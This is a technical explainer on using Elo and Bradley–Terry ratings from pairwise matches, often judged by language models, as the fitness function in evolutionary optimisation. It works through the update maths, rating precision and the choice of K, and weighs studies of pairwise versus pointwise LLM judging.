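# Elo ratings as a fitness function: optimising without a hand-built metric or a reward model

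## Elo ratings and fitness functions

The Elo rating system turns the results of one-against-one contests into a rating for each competitor. A win raises the rating, a loss lowers it, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one competitor will beat the other. Chess federations have used the system to rank players since 1960, and machine-learning researchers use it to rank chatbots and game-playing agents.

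Since at least 2019, researchers have also used Elo ratings as a fitness function, which provides the score an optimiser uses to keep, copy or discard each candidate. A candidate is whatever is being optimised, such as a prompt, a program, an agent, a model or a single response. Elo ratings are attractive for tasks where nobody can write a scoring formula but a person or a language model can often pick the better of two attempts.

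### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary optimiser repeats three steps. It proposes new candidates, usually by altering or combining existing ones. It then evaluates them and selects those with high fitness as material for the next round, discarding the rest. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, apply this loop to AI agents. A language model rewrites an agent's code, the new agent attempts a batch of problems alongside two older agents, and the results help decide which agents the language model works from next.

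Selection can only be as good as the fitness scores it uses. If the fitness function ranks a long-winded answer above a correct one, the loop will produce long-winded answers, however clever the proposals are.

A fitness score traditionally comes from a hand-built metric, such as accuracy on a set of test questions or the running time of a program. In Autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's system for improving a training script, the agent keeps or discards each edit based on the loss on held-out data. Such a metric is convenient, but someone has to be able to define it.

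A reward model removes the need to write a formula for quality. It is a neural network that learns from preference data, typically pairs of outputs in which a person has marked the better one, and can then score outputs it has never seen. Someone still has to collect the data and train the network.

The remaining source is a rating that the optimiser computes from comparisons during the run. Candidates play matches against one another, and the rating system reduces each candidate's record to one number. This requires no scoring formula and no network to train, but each rating applies only to the candidate that earned it. A reward model can score a new prompt immediately, whereas a rating system gives it a default value that means nothing until the prompt has played.

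### The rating and its update

Arpad Elo was a physicist in Milwaukee and a strong chess player. During the 1950s the United States Chess Federation rated its members using Kenneth Harkness's system, which Elo disliked because it seemed arbitrary, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) recounts that the federation's president set up a committee in 1959 to review the system, with Elo as chairman. Elo came to think that rating players was a measurement problem and that no existing system treated it as one. The federation adopted his replacement in 1960, and FIDE, the World Chess Federation, followed in 1970. György Karoly and Roger Cook developed a system on the same principles for the New South Wales Chess Association at almost the same time as Elo.

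Elo believed his method applied to any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) divides a pairwise rating scheme into a part that pairs the competitors, a part that decides each contest and a part that computes the ratings. The comparator decides which of two candidates wins. It can be the rules of a game, a person or a language model. A verdict is one result from the comparator, either a win, a loss or a tie. The pool is the set of candidates and fixed opponents that take part in matches.

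Suppose that candidate A has rating Ra and candidate B has rating Rb. Before they meet, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

After the verdict, A's actual score S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and A's rating changes by

Ra ← Ra + K(S − E)

B's rating follows the same rule, with an expected score of 1 − E and an actual score of 1 − S. K is the step size, which sets how far one verdict moves a rating. The constant 400 sets the scale, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 0.76.

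In this example, A is rated 1000, B is rated 1100 and K = 32. The exponent is 100/400 = 0.25, and 10^0.25 is about 1.778, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 1.778), or 0.36. B's is 0.64. The match has the following possible results.

| Verdict | Change for A | A afterwards | B afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 32 × (1 − 0.36) = +20.5 | 1020.5 | 1079.5 | 2100 |
| Tie | 32 × (0.5 − 0.36) = +4.5 | 1004.5 | 1095.5 | 2100 |
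| A loses | 32 × (0 − 0.36) = −11.5 | 988.5 | 1111.5 | 2100 |

An upset moves the ratings nearly twice as far as the expected result does, which is why they settle. If A wins 36% of its matches against B and loses the rest, its average gain per match (0.36 × 20.5) equals its average loss (0.64 × 11.5), and the gap stays near 100 points. If A wins more often, the gap shrinks until the expected score matches A's actual results. A single win cuts the gap to 59 points and raises A's expected score in a rematch to about 0.42.

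K varies widely between applications. Borthwick and colleagues use 32, a familiar value from chess. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, use 0.1 for agents trained to play simulated football, where chance decides many matches. With that value, A's upset win would have earned it less than a tenth of a point.

### Conservation and the arbitrary zero

A match transfers points from one side to the other, so the ratings in every row of the table add up to 2100, as they did before the match. A's change is K(S − E), and B's change is K((1 − S) − (1 − E)), which equals −K(S − E).

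Elo ratings can therefore fail to show progress. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports that self-play hardly helped to show how the rating of a strong program for Skat, a three-player card game, was developing, because three identical bots gain and lose essentially the same amounts. Likewise, if all the members of a pool improve at the same pace, their average rating doesn't change.

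Matches leave the total number of rating points unchanged only if both sides have the same K. The total also changes when candidates enter or leave the pool, since a new candidate adds its starting rating and a discarded one removes its current rating. Designers sometimes adjust ratings directly as well. Borthwick and colleagues deduct 200 points from a new agent whose predictions on every problem are identical to those of an agent it competed with, which in effect removes the clone from the competition.

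The absolute level of the ratings is as uninformative as their average. Adding 500 to every rating in a pool changes no expected score, because the formula contains only the difference Rb − Ra. Elo classed his scale as an interval scale, like Celsius, on which distances have meaning but the zero is a convention. Celsius has the freezing point of water as a reference, but Elo noted that the chess scale has no such reproducible fixed point.

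The ratings therefore need a fixed reference point, and one option is to fix their mean. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, rates its two groups of agents in separate pools, each with a mean of 1500. It compares ratings only within a group, because agents rated 1600 in different pools are not necessarily equally strong.

Another way is to fix one competitor's rating. *The Token Games* (2026), in which language models duel with puzzles, gives the model whose name comes first alphabetically a rating of exactly 1000 and fits all the others around it. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), which covers 87,958 matches among 167 players, instead sets one of the researchers' own models at 1000 because it lies inside the cluster of models they want to compare. This keeps the error margins on their own models' ratings fairly narrow.

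A fixed opponent also lets an optimiser compare ratings from different times. The members of an evolving pool change between generations, so a rating of 1200 in the fifth generation and a rating of 1200 in the fiftieth are measured against different opponents. An opponent that the designer holds fixed to make these ratings comparable is called an anchor. Both its behaviour and its rating must stay the same, so a model that keeps training while its rating is held at 1000 cannot serve as one.

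### The update as a gradient step

The update rule looks like a rule of thumb, and Elo presented it largely as one. It also has an exact statistical reading. The Bradley–Terry model, which is older than Elo's system, gives every competitor a positive strength β and sets the probability that A beats B at

βa / (βa + βb)

Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale. A strength β corresponds to a rating R = s ln β, where s = 400/ln 10 (about 173.7). With this substitution, the Bradley–Terry win probability becomes Elo's expected score E.

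Now take a single match with a verdict S of 1 or 0. The log-likelihood of that verdict, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, is

ℓ = S ln E + (1 − S) ln(1 − E)

To fit the model, one changes the ratings in the direction that increases ℓ. The derivative of E with respect to Ra is E(1 − E)/s. By the chain rule, the derivative of ℓ with respect to Ra is therefore

[S/E − (1 − S)/(1 − E)] × E(1 − E)/s = (S − E)/s

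The derivative with respect to Rb is the same with a minus sign. A gradient ascent step changes A's rating by K(S − E) and B's by −K(S − E), which is the Elo update. K corresponds to the learning rate in neural network training. The step is stochastic because it uses the likelihood of one match instead of the sum over all matches.

The Elo update is an exact gradient step only when the win probability follows a logistic curve. In *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, Szczecinski (2026) shows that the gradient for a win-probability curve P includes the factor P′/(P(1 − P)), which is constant only for the logistic curve and otherwise varies with the gap between the two players. Elo's own book used the Gaussian curve, so his original system took only approximate gradient steps. Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice, since a stochastic gradient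 is itself an approximation. He also notes that the explicit derivation from the likelihood came much later than the algorithm. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) is an early example.

The derivation shows that an Elo rating estimates the strength that would make the observed verdicts most probable, assuming that one number per candidate is enough to predict them. That assumption fails when A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Instead of updating the ratings after each match, one can also store all the verdicts and maximise their joint likelihood at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prefers this batch fit whenever the full record is available, because the result of sequential updates depends on the order of the matches. Sequential updates are still useful when new candidates keep arriving. Both methods give estimates with statistical error, which shrinks under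 a batch fit as matches accumulate.

### From ranking to selection

For a long time, people in machine learning mainly used Elo ratings to build leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots using crowdsourced comparisons of their answers. The chatbots are finished before they are ranked, and a low rank does not by itself change them.

Liu and colleagues trained a population of 32 agents at two-against-two football and updated the agents' Elo ratings from the match results. They used these ratings to select agents during training, and their appendix explicitly calls Elo the fitness function. Each time an agent became eligible for evolution, the program picked another at random and computed the expected score between them. If the first agent's expected score was below 0.47, which corresponds to a deficit of about 21 Elo points, it received the other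 agent's network weights and roughly half of its hyperparameters, the settings that govern learning. Some of these settings then mutated at random, including the weights on small auxiliary rewards, which are hard to set by hand without distorting the aim. Selection by Elo tied the reward weights to what the researchers cared about, the rate of winning against other agents.

The use of Elo for active selection predates Borthwick and colleagues (2026), who present it as new and contrast it with the "passive ranking" of earlier work. The football agents were selected this way seven years earlier, and *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) selected prompts by Elo ratings from debates between language models. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) extends competition to training a language model, in place of what it calls "static reward optimization".

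The Google system described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. Its language models write research hypotheses, debate them in a tournament and revise them. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues say that the rating is "not the direct optimization target" and that it rises because of the system's feedback loops. This is a fine distinction, because feedback from the tournament also shapes the hypotheses the system writes next.

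### What the comparator contributes

The comparator, not the rating system, supplies the criterion of quality. The two formulas take only a pair of ratings, the constants K and 400, and the verdict S, so any information about good or bad play has to enter through S. Elo acknowledged this, writing that a rating system should estimate the relative strengths of competitors "however strength may be defined", and in chess the rules of the game define it.

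The same Elo arithmetic measures something different when the comparison changes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the evolution of debating strategies and includes two versions of the rating, one for persuasion and one for truth. In the persuasion version, one strategy plays against another, while in the truth version two strategies team up against a question that has its own difficulty rating. Both versions use the same logistic formula, including the constant 400.

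A project that uses Elo ratings can still depend on a hand-built metric. *Auto-Research Arena* compares research methods by their stored values on an objective, such as training time, and the method with the lower value wins. In RoboPhD, an agent beats another by solving more of the same 20 problems, or by scoring higher on them if the task has graded scores. Both use hand-built metrics to decide each comparison, and the Elo rating combines results from different objectives or different batches of problems. When a language model is the judge, the criterion is whatever leads it to prefer one output to the other, whether or not anyone put it in the judge's instructions.

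## When comparisons can replace a metric or a reward model

An optimiser can take its fitness scores from a hand-built metric, a reward model or a rating. These sources differ in what someone has to prepare before the run, how much work it takes to score each new candidate, and whether a candidate can get a meaningful score before it has played a match.

| | Needed before the run | Cost of one new candidate | Score for an unseen candidate |
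|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | A formula, and often labelled examples | One evaluation, which may mean running the candidate on every example | Yes, wherever the formula applies |
| Reward model | Preference data and a training run | One pass through the network for each output | Yes, but it may be wrong for outputs unlike the training data |
| Rating | A comparator and some opponents | Several matches, each with at least one verdict | No, only a default value |

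A rating usually needs less preparation than a hand-built metric or a reward model. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took three published systems that evolve prompts and programs, and replaced the reward with a language model that compares each new candidate with its parent. They argue that a few examples of good and bad output are often easy to collect, but that labelling even one example properly can cost more than running the agent.

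Using comparisons instead of a hand-built metric or a reward model requires more computation per candidate. In their Elo version, the judge compares each new candidate with its parent and three random members of the pool on three examples, which takes 12 verdicts. They estimate that a typical run makes about 2.4 times as many model calls as the same system with its ordinary reward. The gap in tokens is smaller because the judge outputs only one token per verdict.

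Comparing every pair of candidates takes many judgements, since 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), in which language models compare the difficulty of exam questions, recommends judging only a limited set of pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This works because the Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score. If A beats B and B beats C, those results are also evidence that A would beat C, provided the verdicts are reasonably transitive.

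### A reward model is a rating with a network in place of the table

Reward models and Elo ratings usually rest on the same statistical model. A reward model assigns a score r(y) to an output y, and its developers typically train it so that the probability of output A beating output B is

E = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Elo expected score in a different unit. The training step is also familiar. For a verdict S, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights θ is

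(S − E) × ∇θ [r(A) − r(B)]

The factor S − E is the same surprise term used in the Elo update. Comparing A and B in a table of ratings changes only their two entries, because each candidate has its own, but in a network the same comparison also shifts the scores of outputs that nobody has compared, because all outputs share the same weights.

A reward model's shared weights let it score answers it hasn't seen before, but those scores can be wrong. If longer answers won most comparisons in the training data, the model may give a long, bad answer a high score, and the run won't correct that score unless someone collects more data. By contrast, a candidate with an undeserved Elo rating loses points as it plays more matches, as long as the comparator can tell that its answers are bad.

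*Elo-Evolve* uses the raw win or loss as its training reward, which does not require the Bradley–Terry model. It still chooses opponents by their Elo ratings, which are based on that model, so the elimination of Bradley–Terry that the paper lists among its innovations applies only to the reward.

### The objective moves into the comparator

The Elo formula itself needs no objective, hand-written or learned, but a system in which a language model decides the matches still depends on one. The judge is a learned evaluator, and somebody writes its instructions. The pseudocode in *Elo-Evolve* lists the judge as an "RM model", short for reward model. *Elo-Evolve* also has a hand-written rule that gives a response no reward if it is more than 300 words longer than its opponent's, in case the judge favours length. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a separate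 set of grading criteria for every training question before the tournaments began.

Using a general-purpose judge mainly saves the work of collecting preferences and training an evaluator for each task. Its developers have already trained it, and anyone who uses it also adopts the preferences it learned. Matches decided by the rules of a game need no learned evaluator, and neither do matches decided by people, although people are slow.

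A language model that can compare two texts can also score each one from 1 to 10, which is simpler because it needs no opponents or ratings. Elo ratings are therefore worth the extra matches only if the model compares texts more reliably than it scores them.

### The noise condition

*Elo-Evolve* gives a condition for this, which follows from a simple model of noise. Suppose that outputs A and B have true qualities that differ by Δ, with A the better one. A judge that scores them separately adds an independent normal error to each score, with standard deviation σ_score. The difference between the two scores then has mean Δ and variance 2σ_score², because the variances of the two errors add up. The scores put A and B in the right order with probability

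Φ(Δ / (√2 σ_score))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge that compares them directly makes one error, with standard deviation σ_comp, and is right with probability

Φ(Δ / σ_comp)

Since Φ is an increasing function, direct comparison is more accurate whenever

σ_comp < √2 σ_score

If Δ and σ_score both equal 1, two separate scores give the right order 76% of the time. A direct comparison is right 84% of the time with σ_comp = 1, but only 69% with σ_comp = 2. The comparison can be up to 41% noisier than a single score and still be at least as accurate as ordering by scores, because that ordering includes the noise of two scores.

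The condition assumes that errors are independent and have no systematic direction. A judge that favours flattery breaks that assumption whether it scores or compares. The condition also covers only one pair, whereas an optimiser has to spread a limited number of judge calls over many candidates. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in its experiments that a typical score was noisier than a typical comparison, but a comparison yields only one bit of information and a score can yield more.

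*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) works out whether comparisons or numerical scores have the lower worst-case error when both get the same number of samples, spread evenly. With enough samples, the answer depends on the noise level of each format and the range of the items' qualities, not on the number of samples or items.

That result is hard to reconcile with a second claim in *Elo-Evolve*, that reaching a ranking error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons but 1/ε² scores. For an error of 1%, that would be roughly a hundred comparisons against ten thousand scores, up to constant factors. If the claim held generally, comparisons would always be more efficient once the required error was small enough, however noisy they were. The 2015 analysis measures error in the estimated qualities, not in the ranking, so it doesn't directly refute the claim, but it finds no such advantage.

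*Elo-Evolve* doesn't prove the claim and cites general works on learning theory from 1971 to 1999. In that theory, which of the two rates applies depends mainly on whether the labels are noisy. A learner needs about 1/ε examples if some rule available to it fits every label, and in the worst case about 1/ε² if none does. A language model's verdicts are noisy, so using comparisons doesn't by itself guarantee the faster rate.

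### The noise study in Elo-Evolve

*Elo-Evolve* also measured both kinds of noise. Two experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and a third resolved their disagreements. The language model Qwen3-14B then scored each text five times and compared pairs whose expert ratings differed by one to four points. The paper reports an effective noise of 35.65 for ranking by scores and 7.85 for direct comparison, a 4.5-fold reduction.

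The first figure comes from a regression of the model's scores on the experts' ratings. The slope was 0.028, so a text that the experts rated one point higher got only 0.028 points more from the model on average. To express the noise in the experts' units, the paper multiplies the residual standard deviation of 0.707 by √2 and divides by the slope. This conversion is legitimate, but here the slope is almost zero, and the regression explained only 0.3% of the variance. If the regression used one average score per text, as the reported variances suggest, the slope is not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and the true ratio could be almost anything.

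The table compares the results. Its last column gives the accuracy the scores would achieve, calculated by putting the score noise of 35.65 back into the formula above.

| Gap in expert rating | Pairs | Accuracy of direct comparison | Fitted comparison noise | Accuracy implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% | 7.85 | 51.1% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% | 5.80 | 52.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% | 8.13 | 53.4% |
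| 4 | 53 | 56.2% | 25.53 | 54.5% |

At a gap of one point, the 4.5-fold reduction in noise raises accuracy by four percentage points, and the judge is close to guessing in both formats. Each pair got three verdicts. If they mostly agreed, the 95% interval around 55.1% runs from about 49% to 61%, which includes chance.

The noise model also fits badly. It assumes constant comparison noise, but the fitted values range from 5.80 to 25.53, and the judge did worse on the widest gap than on the two middle ones. With the noise fitted at a gap of four, the reduction would be 1.4-fold. The sample sizes are also inconsistent, as the paper states 1,037 pairs with five verdicts each but lists 675 pairs with three.

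The study favours comparison. At gaps of two and three points, the direct verdicts were right about 64% of the time, while the scores were nearly useless. But this judge's scores had almost no relation to expert opinion, so the result is weak evidence about scoring in general.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

Better evidence comes from experiments in which the same judge scores outputs separately (pointwise) and compares them directly (pairwise).

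*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 gave only about 20 distinct scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so competing responses to the same prompt often tied. The results below compare the two formats on 7,000 pairs with reference scores. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieved.

| Format | Ties | Agreement with the reference when not tied | Recovery |
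|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. The scores tied in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one response, and the pairwise judge was right on 78.5% of these, so GPT-5 could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

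*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also found, in a pre-registered test where the true reward was known, that two language models judged descriptions of a lander's situation more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. The stronger model was more accurate than the weaker one at comparing but less accurate at scoring, because it gave so many descriptions a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied.

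In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite. They tested four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges of answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences based on scores.

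Other pairs of answers were built to follow formatting instructions equally well. Pointwise scores correctly tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs. The pairwise judges called a tie on only 2% to 7%, although their instructions allowed ties, and tended to pick the answer with the more striking style. When the assertive answer violated an instruction, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while pointwise accuracy barely changed.

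These findings are compatible because a coarse score hides small differences of every kind, and a forced choice brings them out. Hiding them was right in the matched pairs that Tripathi and colleagues built, where they were purely stylistic, but it lost information in Landesberg's tied pairs, where many of them were real. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) observed both effects in models that judge speech. Pairwise trials revealed a consistent preference for richer content that was missing from the scores, but they also showed that one judge preferred louder recordings to quieter ones it had given the same scores.

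A clear winner is weak evidence of a clear difference in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge 29 deliberately close pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, but for half of the questions the figure was no more than about 5%. The two judges' scores for the answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, though typical scores were above 9, which left little room for a difference. The judges often consistently preferred one answer while scoring both almost the same, and the experiment doesn't show whether they preferred it for its quality or its style.

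A judge model that is good at either pairwise comparison or pointwise scoring isn't necessarily good at the other. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judge models by pairwise and by pointwise performance on the same 100 pairs, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. Landesberg found that, on a sample of 500 prompts with four responses each, plain scores from GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, against 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

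### Evidence from optimisation runs

All of these experiments collected verdicts on fixed outputs. An optimiser uses the verdicts to produce new outputs, and fewer studies have compared the two formats in that setting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested two versions of a system that evolves programs. One scored each program separately, and the other compared each new program with its parent. The comparing version ended with the better program in eight of ten settings, tied in one and narrowly lost in one. On a task where the goal was to maximise the total radius of a set of circles, it reached 1.88, while the scoring version reached 1.12. They report one result per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The two versions also chose parents differently, so the use of comparisons may not explain the whole gap.

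In one experiment, rewards based on pairwise comparisons gave faster early progress than separate scores, but a good scoring method caught up. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to write research reports using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. They kept the judge, the data and the number of training steps the same and changed only how the judge's output became a reward. After one pass through the data, the model trained on pairwise win rates scored 46.3 on a benchmark of research tasks, and the best model trained on separate scores reached 42.8. After the second pass, the pairwise model scored 50.6 and the best model trained on separate scores reached 50.7. The best scoring method by then was GDPO, a variant that takes a separate score for each grading criterion.

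### Conditions for a good substitution

The verdicts must be better than chance on close pairs, because candidates tend to resemble their parents. Results on easy pairs can be misleading, since the pairwise judge in Landesberg's matched pairs was right 94.1% of the time when the quality gap was large but 66.3% when it was small. If verdicts are independent and each is right 66.3% of the time, a majority vote needs about 23 verdicts to be right 95% of the time. It needs about 260 if each is right 55.1% of the time, the accuracy that *Elo-Evolve* measured for its smallest gap.

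Independence is plausible when the candidate is a prompt or a program, which produces a new output for every problem, but much less so when it is a single response. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 repeated verdicts usually matched the majority of 50. But if the judge is consistently biased, repetition only makes the wrong verdict more stable.

The comparison results also have to be mostly transitive. Scoring each item separately always gives a consistent order, but Tripathi and colleagues found that pairwise comparisons violated transitivity in 7.6% of samples with one Llama judge and 10.8% with a smaller one.

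Running a match should take little compute compared with producing a candidate. Storing outputs helps. *Elo-Evolve* generates all its opponents' responses in advance, so a match needs only one new response and one verdict. Even so, comparisons can do worse than scoring on a fixed budget. Ordering four responses takes four scores but six comparisons, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. When Landesberg tested both methods on choosing the best of four responses under a strict token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

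A rating is enough only where the optimiser needs nothing more than an ordering of the candidates. It doesn't show whether the best candidate is good enough to use, or whether the whole pool has stopped improving. Yang and colleagues used an outside benchmark to judge convergence, rather than their tournament rewards, because the opponents changed throughout training. In the Elo version of their prompt experiments, Liu, Wang and colleagues used no metric during evolution, but they reported test scores for the prompts that did best on a labelled validation set.

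Comparisons are most useful where no exact metric exists. Liu, Wang and colleagues used program tasks that do have one, and the version that relied on comparisons alone beat the original system in four of ten settings and lost in six. A hybrid that used comparisons to accept or reject each new program and the exact metric to choose parents did better on the circle-packing task, beating the original system in all four runs.

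## Turning match results into a fitness value

The Elo formula does not specify how to combine verdicts, how many matches each candidate plays and against whom, or what rating a newcomer gets. When each candidate plays only a few matches, these choices can affect selection as much as the candidates' quality does.

### Sequential updates and batch fits

With sequential Elo, the order of the matches can decide which of two equal candidates gets the higher rating. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 with K = 32, play ten matches and win five each. If A wins the first five and loses the last five, A ends at 975 and B at 1025. If A loses the first five instead, the two ratings swap. Late results count for more because each update partly overwrites the earlier ones. A batch Bradley–Terry fit rates A and B equal in both cases, because its likelihood is a product over matches and doesn't depend on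 their order.

In *Elo Uncovered*, an early study of this effect in language model ratings, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models, shuffled the results up to 10,000 times and recomputed the ratings for each order. Unlike chess players, the models stay the same from one match to the next. A single order gave stable ratings when the better model had a 60% chance of winning each match, but the two ratings kept crossing when the chance was close to 50%. The researchers recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders.

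Averaging removes the effect of match order but not the luck in the matches themselves. If the better model wins each match with a probability of 51%, it will lose more than half of 1,000 matches about one time in four, and reshuffling those matches cannot correct the result. The error bars that Boubdir and colleagues give for 100 orders show how stable the average is, not how close it is to the model's true strength.

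Later work increasingly relies on the batch fit. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for evaluating answers to scientific questions, also notes that online Elo depends on the order of comparisons. *am-ELO* (2025) replaces the sequential rule with a maximum-likelihood fit for that reason. It also points out that the likelihood has no unique maximum, which follows from the arbitrary zero of the rating scale. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for jokes written by language models, uses a Bradley–Terry fit as its main rating and adds an Elo rating averaged over ten shuffled orderings of the comparisons as a secondary reference.

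### A batch fit against fixed opponents

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) shows how a batch fit works when the opponents are anchors. Its benchmark tests agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded human games. Each finished agent plays a fixed set of seven opponents, made up of one of the game's built-in bots and six reference agents. The researchers computed the opponents' ratings in advance, with the bot's set at 1000. A new agent's results never change these ratings, so the fit has one unknown, the new agent's rating.

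Let f be the agent's win rate against one opponent and E the expected score that its rating implies. The fit chooses the rating that maximises the sum, over all opponents, of

f ln E + (1 − f) ln(1 − E)

The formula printed in the paper omits the second term and reverses the sign of the rating difference. Taken literally, it has no finite solution. In the corrected form, the derivative is zero when

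Σ f = Σ E

so the agent gets the rating at which its expected wins equal its actual wins. For example, an agent that wins 80% of its matches against an opponent rated 1000 and 50% against one rated 1200 gets about 1216. The first result alone would give 1241 and the second 1200.

The equation has no solution if the agent wins every match. The left side is then 7, but the right side stays below 7 at any finite rating, so the likelihood keeps increasing as the rating goes to infinity. Similarly, if the agent loses every match, its rating goes to minus infinity. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers would then have to add more opponents.

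Perfect records are rare among finished StarCraft agents but common among new candidates in an evolutionary run. A candidate that plays five matches against equals has a 1 in 16 chance of winning or losing them all. Without anchors, the fit also breaks down if the pool can be split into two groups, one of which won every match between them. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* proposes ranking competitors in such cases by their average estimated chance of beating each of the others, which stays finite.

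Another fix is to add one imaginary draw against an anchor to every record. Five wins against opponents rated 1000 then give a rating of about 1417. Under sequential Elo with K = 32, a newcomer starting at 1000 would reach only 1073 after the same five wins. With so few games, the rating depends mostly on the designer's assumptions.

### The precision of a rating

The likelihood also shows how precise a rating can be. As derived earlier, one match contributes (S − E)/s to the slope of the log-likelihood, where s is about 173.7. Differentiating again gives −E(1 − E)/s², and the size of this curvature is the information in one match. The information from n matches adds up, so when the opponents' ratings are known, the standard error of the candidate's rating is approximately

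s / √(n E(1 − E))

For opponents of equal strength, E = 0.5 and the standard error is 2s/√n, or about 347/√n. This is roughly 155 points after 5 matches and 35 after 100, and reaching 10 points takes about 1,200 matches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rounder 400/√n, which would be right for opponents that the candidate beats about three times in four.

These errors are large compared with the improvements that selection is meant to detect. A child that beats its parent 55% of the time is 35 points stronger, and one that wins 51% is 7 points stronger. The table shows how often the better of two candidates gets the higher rating if each plays separate matches against equal opponents. It uses a normal approximation, which is rough for five matches.

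| Matches per candidate | Standard error of each rating | Better one wins 51% head to head | Wins 55% | Wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 51% | 56% | 63% |
| 20 | 78 | 53% | 62% | 74% |
| 100 | 35 | 56% | 76% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 67% | 99% | over 99% |

After five matches, selection between candidates of similar strength is only slightly better than chance. An evolutionary run can still make progress, because a small advantage adds up over many generations, but it wastes much of its computation on candidates that were merely lucky.

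Direct matches distinguish two candidates more efficiently than matches against other opponents. If A and B each play n matches against others, the difference between their ratings includes the errors of both and has a standard error of 491/√n. If they play each other 2n times instead, the standard error is 246/√n. Direct play therefore needs a quarter as many matches for the same precision.

### Choosing K

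A batch fit becomes more precise with every match, but sequential Elo with a constant K does not. Its ratings eventually fluctuate around the true values, and *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that the fluctuations vanish only as K goes to zero. Szczecinski gives their variance as approximately sK/2, so with K = 32 the standard deviation is about 53 points, however many matches the candidates play.

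A small K reduces the noise but corrects rating errors slowly. When a candidate plays fixed opponents of about its own strength, each match removes on average a fraction K/(4s) of the error in its rating. The table shows both effects. Its last column gives the number of matches a batch fit needs to be as precise as sequential Elo ever gets. This number comes from setting sK/2 equal to the batch fit's squared standard error, 4s²/n.

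| K | Long-run standard deviation | Matches to halve an initial error | Equivalent batch fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 75 points | 7 | 22 matches |
| 32 | 53 points | 15 | 43 matches |
| 16 | 37 points | 30 | 87 matches |
| 8 | 26 points | 60 | 174 matches |
| 0.1 | 3 points | 4,800 | 13,900 matches |

The simulations by Boubdir and colleagues contain an example of each problem. With K = 16, their averages over 100 match orders have standard errors of about 3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points for a single order, close to the 37 in the table. With K = 1, model C was rated above B, although B beat C in 51% of matches. A beat B in 75%, and all three started at 1400. These win rates correspond to ratings of about 1530, 1339 and 1332 for A, B and C. The averages were 1526, 1341 and 1333 with K = 16, but 1496, 1343 and 1361 with K = 1.

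Boubdir and colleagues treat this result as a failure of transitivity, though they also suspect that K = 1 was too conservative. The low K is enough to explain the result. C lost slightly more often than it won, but it played only B, so its rating could fall only after B's had fallen, and with K = 1 neither rating had time to converge. Their advice to use a smaller K for closely matched models therefore holds only if there are enough matches for the ratings to converge.

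If the comparator and opponents are fixed, an unedited prompt has a constant strength. All its matches are equally relevant, so it makes sense to use a batch fit or to lower K as matches accumulate. Another method is to keep K constant and average each rating over time. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that these averages approximate the true ratings well with high probability.

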